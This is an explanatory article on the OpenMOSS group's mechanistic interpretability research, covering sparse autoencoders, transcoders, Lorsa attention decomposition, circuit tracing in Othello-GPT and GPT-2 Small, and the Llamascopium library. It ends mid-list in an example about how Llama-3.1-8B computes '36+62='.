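# Mechanistic interpretability at Xipeng Qiu's OpenMOSS group: circuits, attention units and shared features

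## The group, its open library and the ideas the papers share

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, by examining their internal parts. Xipeng Qiu leads OpenMOSS, a language-model research group at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Zhengfu He runs its interpretability project, and Qiu is the last or corresponding author of the papers. Since February 2024, the team has published methods for breaking a model's computation into small readable parts and tracing how those parts affect one another, and an open-source library for training and inspecting them.

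In the README of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, which is the library's current name, the team dates its work as follows:

- February 2024: *Dictionary learning improves patch-free circuit discovery in mechanistic interpretability*, which looks for circuits in Othello-GPT, a small model of a board game.
- May 2024: Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trace circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.
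- October 2024: *Towards Universality*, a comparison of Transformers with Mamba, a different architecture.
- October 2024: *Llama Scope*, a release of sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.
- April 2025: *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, which introduces Lorsa, a stand-in for an attention layer made of thousands of small heads.
- August 2025: *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, on why many learned features never activate.
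- September 2025: *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which follows features through a training run.
- February 2026: *Bridging the Attention Gap*, on complete replacement models, which combine Lorsa with a similar stand-in for the other layers.

The team has since trained a second set of dictionaries, Llama Scope 2. It appears as an April 2026 release on the *Qwen3-1.7B* (2026) page of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Visitors to the site can also generate circuit graphs for that model with the February 2026 method (Neuronpedia, 2026).

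### Inside a Transformer

Most of these papers study Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Because each layer's output is added to the stream, a researcher can draw the model as a graph in which each node is a block and each arrow is what one block passes to a later one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a two-layer model.

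A layer has two blocks. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and is non-linear, so doubling its input need not double its output. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working side by side, and each head has two halves: the QK circuit (query and key) sets from which token to which information moves, and the OV circuit (output and value) sets what information moves. For one head, with $x_i$ and $x_j$ as the residual streams at tokens $i$ and $j$, the two halves are

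$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the score, rescaled so that the weights over all visible tokens add up to one. If we hold the $p_{ij}$ fixed, the OV half is linear, and its matrix $W_O W_V$ is the same for every input. OpenMOSS's circuit work relies heavily on this.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting [B] after [A][B] ... [A]. It takes two attention layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding B also records that A came just before it. When A appears again, the QK circuit of a head in the later layer matches it with that record, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies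 B into the prediction. Real models are more complicated than this. In the two-layer model of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the query, key and value signals ran mainly through the first MLP, which an induction head does not need.

### Patching

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by patching. In activation patching, they run the model, replace one internal activation with another value (such as its value on a different prompt or an average over many prompts) and measure how the output changes. Path patching is narrower because it replaces only the effect that one component has along one path.

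*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives a clear example from models that had learned logical tasks. Some components belonged to the circuit for a compound task such as AND-OR but to none of the circuits for the simple tasks inside it. When the researchers replaced the activations of all these components with averages in one model, accuracy fell on all five compound tasks but stayed between 99.5% and 100% on the simple ones. This is good evidence that the components matter for combining the simple tasks but not for performing them individually.

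Patching can mislead, though. When a researcher disables one component, others sometimes compensate, so an important component can look unnecessary. Patching is also slow because it requires a separate intervention for every candidate connection, so the running time grows with the number of components, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This is manageable for a small model with a dozen heads per layer, but much less so for the units in the OpenMOSS papers, which number in the thousands per layer.

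### Features and sparse autoencoders

The papers use so many units because heads and individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, which makes a circuit diagram built from them hard to read. The common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one recognisable thing, such as "this token is inside square brackets". With more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, and any one neuron carries part of many features.

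A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. The example on the front page of the documentation for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* uses Pythia-160M, a small open model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The model reads ordinary text, and at one layer the software collects one vector $x$ of 768 numbers per token. The SAE then does the following:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E\, x + b_E) \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

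The first formula is the encoder, which expands the 768 numbers to 6,144 (an "expansion factor" of 8), keeps the 50 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of the remaining features. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $f$ is how strongly that feature is active. The third is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Training reduces this loss over 800 million tokens, or about 195,000 steps at the example's batch size of 4,096.

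The network can use at most 50 of its 6,144 features at once, under one per cent of the dictionary. Without this limit, it could copy the 768 numbers perfectly using features that mean nothing. Under the limit, the easiest way to make a good copy is to learn directions that recur in the data, and these often turn out to be things a person can name. This isn't guaranteed, because the loss doesn't reward features for being understandable.

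Ge and colleagues used an older method to keep $f$ sparse, in which the encoder only sets negative values to zero (a function called ReLU) and the loss has an extra term, $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, that penalizes the total activation. This penalty shrinks every feature, including those that ought to be strongly active. TopK avoids the shrinkage but sets the same limit on active features for every token, whether it is a comma or part of the key step in a proof. In its guide *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenMOSS recommends BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit across a whole batch so that some tokens can use more features than others.

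### Transcoders and linear graphs

An SAE reconstructs an activation but does not describe the step that produced it. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure but learns to predict the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$, so the loss becomes $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. Because a transcoder imitates the MLP's input-output behaviour, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, it can replace the MLP.

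This swap may look pointless, since a transcoder is itself a two-layer network with a non-linear function in the middle. The answer Ge and colleagues give is that the middle of a transcoder consists of sparse, readable features. Suppose an earlier feature $i$ has activation $f_i$. Its contribution to a later transcoder feature $j$, before the cut-off at zero, is

$$f_i \cdot (W_E^{\text{later}}\, W_D^{\text{earlier}})_{ji}$$

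and the second factor is the same for every input. A connection that mattered in one sentence will very likely matter in another, unless something else suppresses the later feature. Through the original MLP there is no such fixed connection, only approximations that hold near one input.

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders and holding the attention weights fixed makes each direct link between active features linear. Ge and colleagues can then compute how much each feature contributes to an output with one forward and one backward pass, without patching. Their procedure, hierarchical attribution, removes weak features during the backward pass, so an earlier feature's score excludes influence that passes through features left out of the final circuit. They ran a small test on one widely used task, with 20 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should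 be completed with "Mary". Across 30 levels of sparsity, the resulting circuits consistently recovered more of the model's output than circuits from the standard method, which removes weak features only after the backward pass.

The same paper revisits induction at the level of features. In the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM.", a feature in GPT-2 Small becomes active on the second "Web" and raises the score of "M". One feature for the token "M", at its first occurrence, supplies 35.0% of that activation, and seven related features supply another 33.0%, mostly through a single head in layer 5. On the QK side, a "Web" feature at the second occurrence matches a feature at the first "M" that means "the previous token was Web", which comes mainly from a head in layer 2. This is the standard induction circuit, with the features identifying what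 information each head carries. The authors picked the sentence by hand, and the percentages apply only to it.

The method also has limitations. Error terms capture what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct, but nobody can interpret them, and the authors drop them from the graph even though they are known to help the model's performance. Because the method holds attention fixed, explaining why a head attended where it did requires a separate analysis of the QK half. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, puts approaches like this in a separate family, in which researchers first build a more readable replacement for the model and then search it for circuits. A circuit found this way therefore describes the original model only as far as the replacement matches it.

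### The library

Llamascopium organizes this work as a pipeline. The first stage runs a language model over text and collects activations at chosen points. For training, it shuffles them across documents and positions, because an SAE processes one vector at a time without using context. This stage takes up most of the training time. According to OpenMOSS, the Pythia example typically takes about six hours when the model generates activations on the fly and about 30 minutes when they are already on disk. Storing the activations takes about 1.2 terabytes for one layer of a very small model.

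The library can split training across many processors. OpenMOSS's *Distributed Guidelines* shows an example with eight GPUs in a two-by-four grid. Each group of four processes half of the data, and each GPU within a group holds a quarter of the dictionary. Splitting the dictionary matters more for big projects, since a dictionary with millions of features may not fit on one GPU. The library also runs on Ascend NPUs, Huawei's AI chips.

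The analysis stage feeds text through the model again, this time in order, and records how often each feature is active, how strongly, and in which passages. OpenMOSS's *Analyze Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of feature 7893 in a transcoder for layer 13 of Qwen3-1.7B. The feature was active about 1.2 million times in 473 million tokens, or roughly once in 390. Its strongest passages include a puzzle in which whoever removes the last stone wins, a description of a game-tree search that stops at a given depth, and code with a setting called "StopOnDuplicateToken". The feature's label, "termination condition", fits those three well but fits the fifth passage, a rule about which characters are valid in a mathematical expression, less obviously. Users can also check which output tokens a feature directly promotes, or have another language model (GPT-4o in the example) propose a label,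 which the team calls an imperfect method. MongoDB stores the results, and users can browse them in a web interface or preview single features in the terminal.

Besides plain SAEs and transcoders, the library supports these types of dictionary:

- Lorsa, for attention layers.
- Crosscoders, which read from and write to several places at once with one shared set of features.
- Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. As OpenMOSS's *Models* explains, a model with $L$ layers then needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, which comes to 78 for a model of 12 layers.
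- MOLT, short for mixture of linear transforms.

The OpenMOSS team says in the README that the pipeline's design is "highly inspired" by SAELens, an earlier library for training SAEs, and that its code relies heavily on TransformerLens, a tool for reading a model's activations. Users can convert a trained SAE to SAELens format if it uses ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold). The library can load an SAE from SAELens only if it is a plain SAE, and cannot load it in distributed form.

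The project began as Language-Model-SAEs, with a package called lm-saes. That package is now just a wrapper that installs llamascopium and forwards everything to it, so older code should keep working. Both packages are at version 2.0.0b34, where the "b" means beta. The Python package index checked that release on 18 April 2026 and warns that it may not be stable for production use (PyPI, *lm-saes*, 2026). There is no later version on the project's own pages.

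The library shows other signs of being research software. An earlier README for OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024) included a warning that the examples were out of date and that "some parallelism strategies are not working due to lack of bandwidth". The warning was still there after the September 2025 paper came out, but has since been removed. The guide's section on resuming an interrupted training run is still a placeholder, and a comment in the source code notes an unfixed bug in saving checkpoints when one sweep includes several training runs. The examples also contain errors that could confuse newcomers. The text of the Pythia example names layer 5 where its code uses layer 6, and one of the printed analysis scripts is missing a comma, so it will not run as printed.

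## Tracing circuits without patching in Othello-GPT

OpenMOSS's first circuit paper was *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024). It tried to avoid patching by using the model's weights and the activations from a single run to work out which earlier features cause a later one to activate.

They studied Othello-GPT, a Transformer that reads the moves of an Othello game and predicts the legal next moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any straight run of the opponent's discs that lies between it and another of the player's discs. The training games are synthetic, so the model learns the rules but no tactics. The game suits this kind of research because researchers can always check their findings against the true state of the board.

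The researchers trained a smaller version of Othello-GPT, with 6 layers instead of 8, a residual stream of 128 dimensions, 512 neurons in each MLP and 1.2 million parameters. They also left out dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages redundant copies. Accuracy at predicting legal moves fell from 99.9% to 99.5%.

### Where to train the dictionaries

He and colleagues trained one dictionary on the token embeddings and one on the output of each attention and MLP block. The residual stream adds these up, so the input to any later block is also a sum of features.

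They also considered training dictionaries on the residual stream or on the hidden layer inside the MLP. In the residual stream, a single dictionary shared by all layers would have to represent activations that change a lot with depth. Separate dictionaries would describe a block's input and output in different sets of directions, so a researcher could not subtract one from the other to see what the block had added. The MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream in this model. A dictionary there needs about 16 times as many parameters, and some of its features may point in directions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, so they would have no effect on the rest of the model.

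The dictionaries were fairly poor. Each had 1,024 features, but about 75% were dead, leaving roughly 256 to describe the output of an MLP with 512 neurons. In the later MLPs, the number of features active at once sometimes approached 128, the full dimension of the residual stream, so the description was hardly sparse. The paper attributes this partly to a sparsity penalty that was too weak and partly to Othello, where a model has to represent much of the board at every move. Many features were still interpretable. Some marked the square of the latest move, and others marked who held a square, whether it was empty, or whether it was legal to play there.

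### Three kinds of attribution

Suppose $x_j$ is the input to a block at token $j$. In terms of features, it is

$$x_j \approx \sum_k f_{k,j}\, d_k$$

where $f_{k,j}$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the dictionaries below the block. The model also rescales this vector by its standard deviation before the block reads it. He and colleagues treat that number as a constant, fixed at its value in the run, which keeps the sum linear.

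**The OV circuit.** With the attention weights $p^h_{ij}$ held fixed, each head $h$ applies the same matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ to every token. To find what activates a later feature $Y$, we put the sum of features into the attention formula and multiply by $w_Y$, the row of the encoder that detects $Y$. The result has one term for each head, token and earlier feature:

$$\text{contribution}_{k,j,h \to Y} = p^h_{ij}\, f_{k,j}\; w_Y^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, d_k$$

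Apart from biases and dictionary errors, these terms add up to the activation of $Y$ before the cut-off at zero.

**The QK circuit.** An attention score depends on two tokens and is linear in each of them, so it splits into pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \sum_k \sum_l f_{k,i}\, f_{l,j}\; d_k^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_l$$

The researchers estimate that about 1,000 features are active in each residual stream, so a single score can have around a million terms. They look at the largest. For example, one head in layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. When it attended from move 14 to move 13, the largest terms paired signs that move 14 was Black's with signs that move 13 was White's. Some of these signs were features and others were position embeddings, which are informative because the players usually alternate.

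**The MLP.** Here the calculation is no longer exact. The MLP computes $z = W_{in}x$, multiplies each entry of $z$ by a gate $\sigma(z)$, and applies an output matrix $W_{out}$. With ReLU, the gate is 1 for positive entries and 0 for negative ones, while other common activation functions have a smoother gate. He and colleagues take the gate values from the actual run and freeze them. They call the resulting score the Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC):

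$$\mathrm{ADC}_{k \to Y} = w_Y^{\top} W_{out}\big[(W_{in}\, f_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{in}\,x)\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The contributions from all inputs still add up to the MLP's real output, up to dictionary error. ADC divides the credit among features only approximately, because it leaves out each feature's effect on the gates.

### How a disc changes colour

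The paper's main example comes from move 8 of a game. With rows lettered from a and columns numbered from 1, White plays b-4. Black has a disc at c-3, and White has one at d-2 on the same diagonal, so c-3 flips to white. (One of the paper's figures numbers columns from 0 and shows the same line as b-3, c-2 and d-1.) By the end of layer 1, feature L1M379 is active and signals the new owner of c-3. L1M379 is feature 379 in the dictionary for the layer-1 MLP, with layers counted from 0. An A in place of the M stands for attention.

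Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model stores each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to a player, rather than as black or white. In He and colleagues' example, white discs are "mine" at move 8, which White played, and black discs are "mine" at move 7.

The three features with the largest ADC for L1M379 all come from the layer-0 attention block. Each retrieves one of the last three moves, with its colour: White at d-2, Black at c-3 and White at b-4. The paper concludes that the MLP works as an AND gate, which marks c-3 as flipped when all three are present. This is plausible, but a list of contributions can't establish it, because a unit that added the three inputs would produce the same list. The AND interpretation relies on the rules of Othello. Removing the three features one at a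 time would test it directly, but the paper reports no such test for this circuit.

One of the three features, L0A629, receives contributions from attention heads 6 and 7, while the other two depend on head 7 alone. This was the group's first evidence for attention superposition, the hypothesis that several heads can share one attention function and one head can hold several. The evidence comes from a single feature on a single input, and the two heads might just be duplicating the same computation.

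One layer later, the authors found no significant sign of sharing. Feature L2A474 gathers the updated state of several squares. Head 5 copies this information from White's moves, and head 2 copies it from Black's. For each of the feature's top three inputs, one head supplied between 105% and 113% of the total, and the other heads were close to zero. Those three inputs explain only a small part of the feature's activation, though the authors say that most of the other inputs have the same or nearly the same meaning.

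Other researchers have found similar rules in the original, larger Othello-GPT, which has 25 million parameters. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report from 2024, describes a rule that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule ignores the colours of those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. An AND gate in this model may therefore check less than the rules of the game require.

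Generalizing from one clean circuit is also hard. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) describes a neuron that seemed to flip discs along one diagonal and passed a test on one example. The author then sorted neurons by the flipping rule they appeared to follow, and at each move disabled every neuron except those whose rule applied. This predicted flips no better than disabling all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were left on. The author says a bug could have caused this result, but concludes that researchers should check randomly chosen rules before building a theory on ones that look good.

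He and colleagues acknowledge this limit, presenting selected cases on particular inputs and claiming no universal understanding of the model. Their flipping example also comes from early in a game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that near the end of a game the model often computes legal moves before it computes the board state, so it may rely on different circuits there.

### How it compares with patching

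The paper distinguishes two ways to patch a feature. Causal patching removes the feature and reruns the rest of the model. Direct patching removes only the feature's direct contribution to one later block and reruns that block. The researchers expect their method to match direct patching for the OV and QK circuits, so they tested only the MLPs. From each of 10 games, they took the three most active features in each of the six MLPs, 180 in all, and used each method to list the top five contributors to each feature. The average overlap (features on both lists divided by features on either) was 0.68. Lists that share four of their five features have an overlap of 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four.

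The paper also presents the method as more efficient, which is true only in comparison with causal patching. With $n$ earlier features, causal patching takes on the order of $n$ runs of the whole model. Direct patching takes on the order of $n$ runs of one block, and the paper's table lists the same amount of compute for this method. Unlike direct patching, the method never feeds a block an artificial activation, which the block might handle in unusual ways. The paper recommends it as "an efficient alternative to feature ablation" and does not claim that it is much better.

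The method fails in three situations, the first of which involves attention. The QK formula explains each score separately, but softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A token can gain attention because its own score rose or because the others fell, and the formula doesn't compare the scores.

ADC also misses features that work by switching neurons off. Suppose a ReLU neuron lowers feature $Y$ by an amount equal to its activation, and an earlier feature pushes that neuron's input from 2 down to −1. The neuron turns off and $Y$ rises by 2. But the gate is 0, so ADC attributes none of this effect to the earlier feature through that neuron. Patching would detect it, since removing the earlier feature would turn the neuron back on.

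The third problem is an OR gate, such as

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

If $a = b = 1$, the input to the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and $c = 1$. ADC attributes all of $c$ to the constant 1 and none to $a$ or $b$. Patching one feature at a time also misses their effect, because with $a$ set to 0, the ReLU's input is 0 and $c$ is still 1. Only setting both to 0 makes $c$ 0. He and colleagues suspect that this happened with feature L4M319, where ADC identified two bias terms as the main causes.

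### Replacing the frozen gate

Even when ADC works, its results hold only for the input it was run on, because the gates change between inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example of this limitation in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Patching on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but in other sentences the surname feature may be active without the later one.

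Both they and Ge and colleagues switched to transcoders in mid-2024, which left no gate to freeze. Later evidence suggests that a transcoder is also better than an SAE at finding an MLP's real parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model whose MLP units are known by construction. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the MLP's output, and the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was about 53% higher.

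Ge and colleagues also automated the search, which He and colleagues had done one step at a time. Their method, hierarchical attribution, scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Ge and colleagues prove that the scores of a circuit's starting points, the word and position embeddings, add up to the part of the output that the circuit explains, so they can measure that part without running the model again. However, the algorithm as published drops every feature that scores below a positive threshold, so its circuits leave out features whose overall effect on the output is negative.

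One of the paper's hand-traced examples is a feature in GPT-2 Small's layer-1 attention block that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a layer-0 feature for the opening bracket supplies 104.1% of the layer-1 feature's activation at the "1"s, 102.6% at the "2" and 314.2% at the "3". Shares above 100% mean that other features reduce the activation, mainly a feature for the closing bracket. The share jumps at the "3" because the inner bracket has just closed. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passes through a single attention head.

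The paper's other main result comes from comparing the "Mary and John" sentence with a version that swaps the first two names. The answer is "Mary" both times, and the circuits involve the same attention heads, which fits earlier work on this task, but the features are completely different. The model finds the name through features that mark a person mentioned after "and" when "Mary" comes second, and through features that mark the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" comes first. Someone analyzing only the heads would see one mechanism. Ge and colleagues call their explanation non-rigorous, and it depends on feature labels, at least one of which GPT-4 wrote.

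These circuits are also only as accurate as the transcoders, which explain 94.2% of the variance in the MLP's output in layer 0 but only 72.8% in layer 6. Training was slow too, taking about 20 hours per dictionary on a high-end GPU.

### Are the dictionaries necessary?

All of this work assumes that single neurons are too muddled to serve as the units of a circuit. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are", and compared neurons with SAE features from OpenMOSS's own Llama Scope. They judged each circuit by whether it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is set to its average, and by whether disabling it removes the behaviour.

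Two changes closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output as the "neuron" baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the output matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also switched to an attribution method called RelP, after which about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. RelP freezes attention weights, normalization and the MLP's gates, so it relies on the same step as ADC. Arora and colleagues then checked the final circuits by intervening on the original model, which the ADC work did not do.

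The same approach worked on a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers picked out 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups, with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer. They concede that neuron circuits are still too large for a person to read easily.

Their comparison covers SAEs but not transcoders. In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Across 13 public transcoders, they found many features that closely match a single neuron. These features typically account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but early layers have far fewer of them. When they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most of the features that appeared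 in both closely matched a single neuron. They also built a replacement for the MLP from its most active neurons plus a small trained correction. It preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching feature and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neurons almost never did. Neurons are also easy to interpret only when strongly active, because their weaker activations mix several meanings.

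The evidence from Othello is mixed. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short decision trees based on the board could predict 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 of the larger model reasonably well. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders on a model of six-by-six Othello. Simple rules described 58.1% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in layer 5. Zhang argues that sparse features allow cleaner rules than neurons do, but the two studies can't confirm this because they used different models, boards and scores. The drop in later layers is a problem for circuit tracing because a few features that are hard to interpret can make the whole circuit hard to interpret. Zhang considers complete tracing of even this small model an open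 challenge.

For MLPs, a dictionary now has to beat a baseline that needs no training and leaves no reconstruction error. He and colleagues did not compare their dictionaries, which have about half as many live features as the MLP has neurons, with that baseline. The case for training a dictionary is strongest in early layers and for narrow concepts. Attention has no equivalent baseline. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role, but nothing similar picks out single coordinates of an attention block's output. The obvious units there are the heads, but L0A629 was already some evidence that a function can be split between them.

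## Splitting attention into small readable heads

In Othello-GPT, OpenMOSS found a feature, L0A629, whose activation came from two attention heads. In April 2025, the group published a method for separating such shared functions. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis of attention superposition. They use "attention units" to mean the separate functions that heads carry out, alone or together. Their method, Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), is designed to give each unit its own head.

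### Evidence for attention superposition

Some heads clearly do more than one thing. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy text, handle acronyms and compare numbers. Most heads are harder to describe. He and colleagues cite a project that tried to interpret the heads in GPT-2 and failed for more than 90% of them. Superposition would explain this, but each head might instead do one thing that is too complicated to recognise.

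*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* gives more specific evidence that heads share functions. It describes a feature for questions starting with "Which" that multiple heads compute together. Researchers at Anthropic also built a toy model that fits five attention units into two heads. However, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a simpler follow-up in which one head made a prediction and the other cancelled it when it was wrong. Because the two heads did different things, the researchers thought this was more like building a complex feature out of simple ones.

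The best evidence from a real language model also comes from Anthropic. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained "multitoken transcoders" with 100,000 features on an 18-layer Transformer. Each feature reads from one token and writes to others, using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Some of that gap is expected because a mix of heads is more flexible than one head. But the single-head features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The team calls this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

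If the hypothesis is right, several heads can deliver a feature together while each head's attention pattern also serves other features. Circuit tracing then can't use any single pattern to explain why the information moved.

### How Lorsa works

Lorsa receives the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict that layer's output, as a transcoder does for an MLP. Each Lorsa head computes

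$$v_j = w_v^{\top} x_j \qquad\qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, written $p_{ij}$ in the earlier formulas. In an ordinary head of Llama-3.1-8B, the value $v_j$ is a list of 128 numbers. In a Lorsa head it is one number, so the head reads along a single direction, $w_v$. The head's activation $z_i$ is also one number, and the head writes it along a single direction, $w_o$.

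At each token, Lorsa keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations and drops the rest:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Training minimizes the mean squared error between $\hat{y}_i$ and the real layer's output. He and colleagues trained a Lorsa module for every layer of two models, sampling from 800 million tokens of text for each.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
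|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

The table shows far fewer QK circuits than heads. Ideally, each head would have its own one-dimensional QK circuit too, but Lorsa's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the queries and keys smaller than those of the original heads. Giving every head a full-sized QK circuit would require too many parameters, so groups of 64 heads (in Pythia) or 128 (in Llama) share one. The number of parameters per head is then the same as if each had its own one-dimensional QK circuit.

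Lorsa's thousands of heads therefore share only 96 or 256 attention patterns. The paper acknowledges that a group of heads with the same QK weights is almost identical to one ordinary head with a sparsity limit on each of its output dimensions. It still treats the members as separate heads because they often do related but distinct things, and because some groups have no clear theme.

They also checked whether Lorsa just copies the original QK circuits. Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when the QK weights were fixed at their original values, and 11.2% when they were trained. Lorsa therefore learns something new about where to attend, but the improvement is small.

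### Reading a head

The formula for $z_i$ is a sum over earlier tokens, so it shows how much each token contributed to the head's activation. He and colleagues call these contributions, $A_{ij}v_j$, the z pattern. It is more informative than the attention weights alone, because a token can receive a high attention weight and still contribute almost nothing. Researchers can compute a similar pattern for a feature from an SAE trained on an attention layer's output, but they must sum contributions from all the original heads, each with its own attention pattern.

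One small head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". When "thank you" appears early in a text and "thank" comes up again, the head's QK circuit matches the second "thank" with the earlier "you", which is represented as a "you" preceded by "thank". Its OV circuit reads the "you" feature there and promotes "you" as the next token. Two of the model's original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to this small head. In a separate path-patching test, head 5.0 mattered much more for induction as a whole, scoring 4.00 against 0.62 for head 5.7.

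To test interpretability on a larger scale, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain each head from the eight passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o then used its explanation to predict the head's activations on four strongly activating passages and four random ones. They ran the same test on z patterns. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, each between 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with 15 ties. This supports the paper's claim that the two are about equally interpretable. Scores for both fell in deeper layers.

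The team also used path patching to find Lorsa versions of several known head types, including induction heads, successor heads and attention sinks, which attend to the start of the text. The Lorsa versions are usually narrower. There are separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian text, and other heads respond to Apple products or to "public static" in Java code. Some may be too narrow or redundant, since three heads in layer 6 all have the label "abbreviations in parentheses". The version of the paper that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference adds "subtoken induction heads", which work on characters instead of whole tokens. Such a head could help a model continue a repeated word that the tokenizer has split differently the second time.

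In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction, from every later token in the sentence. The authors hypothesize that these "thematic anchors" keep the model's vocabulary on topic.

In their 2025 paper, He and colleagues give two figures for the proportion of Lorsa heads that represent units shared by several original heads: about 25% in the main text and about half in the appendix. The appendix figure comes from counting how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads need only one, a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more. The 25% figure would fit a stricter definition of sharing, but the paper doesn't give one. Both figures assume that Lorsa has found the model's real units, but its training might have merged two similar units from different heads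 into one.

### Fetching the numbers in "36+62="

The paper's clearest example is how Llama-3.1-8B completes "36+62=". To predict the answer, the model has to bring both numbers to the last token. Six Lorsa heads do this, three for each number. The researchers plotted each head's activity over a 100-by-100 grid of possible sums to see what it responds to.

The three heads for the first number respond when it

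- is between 27 and 43,
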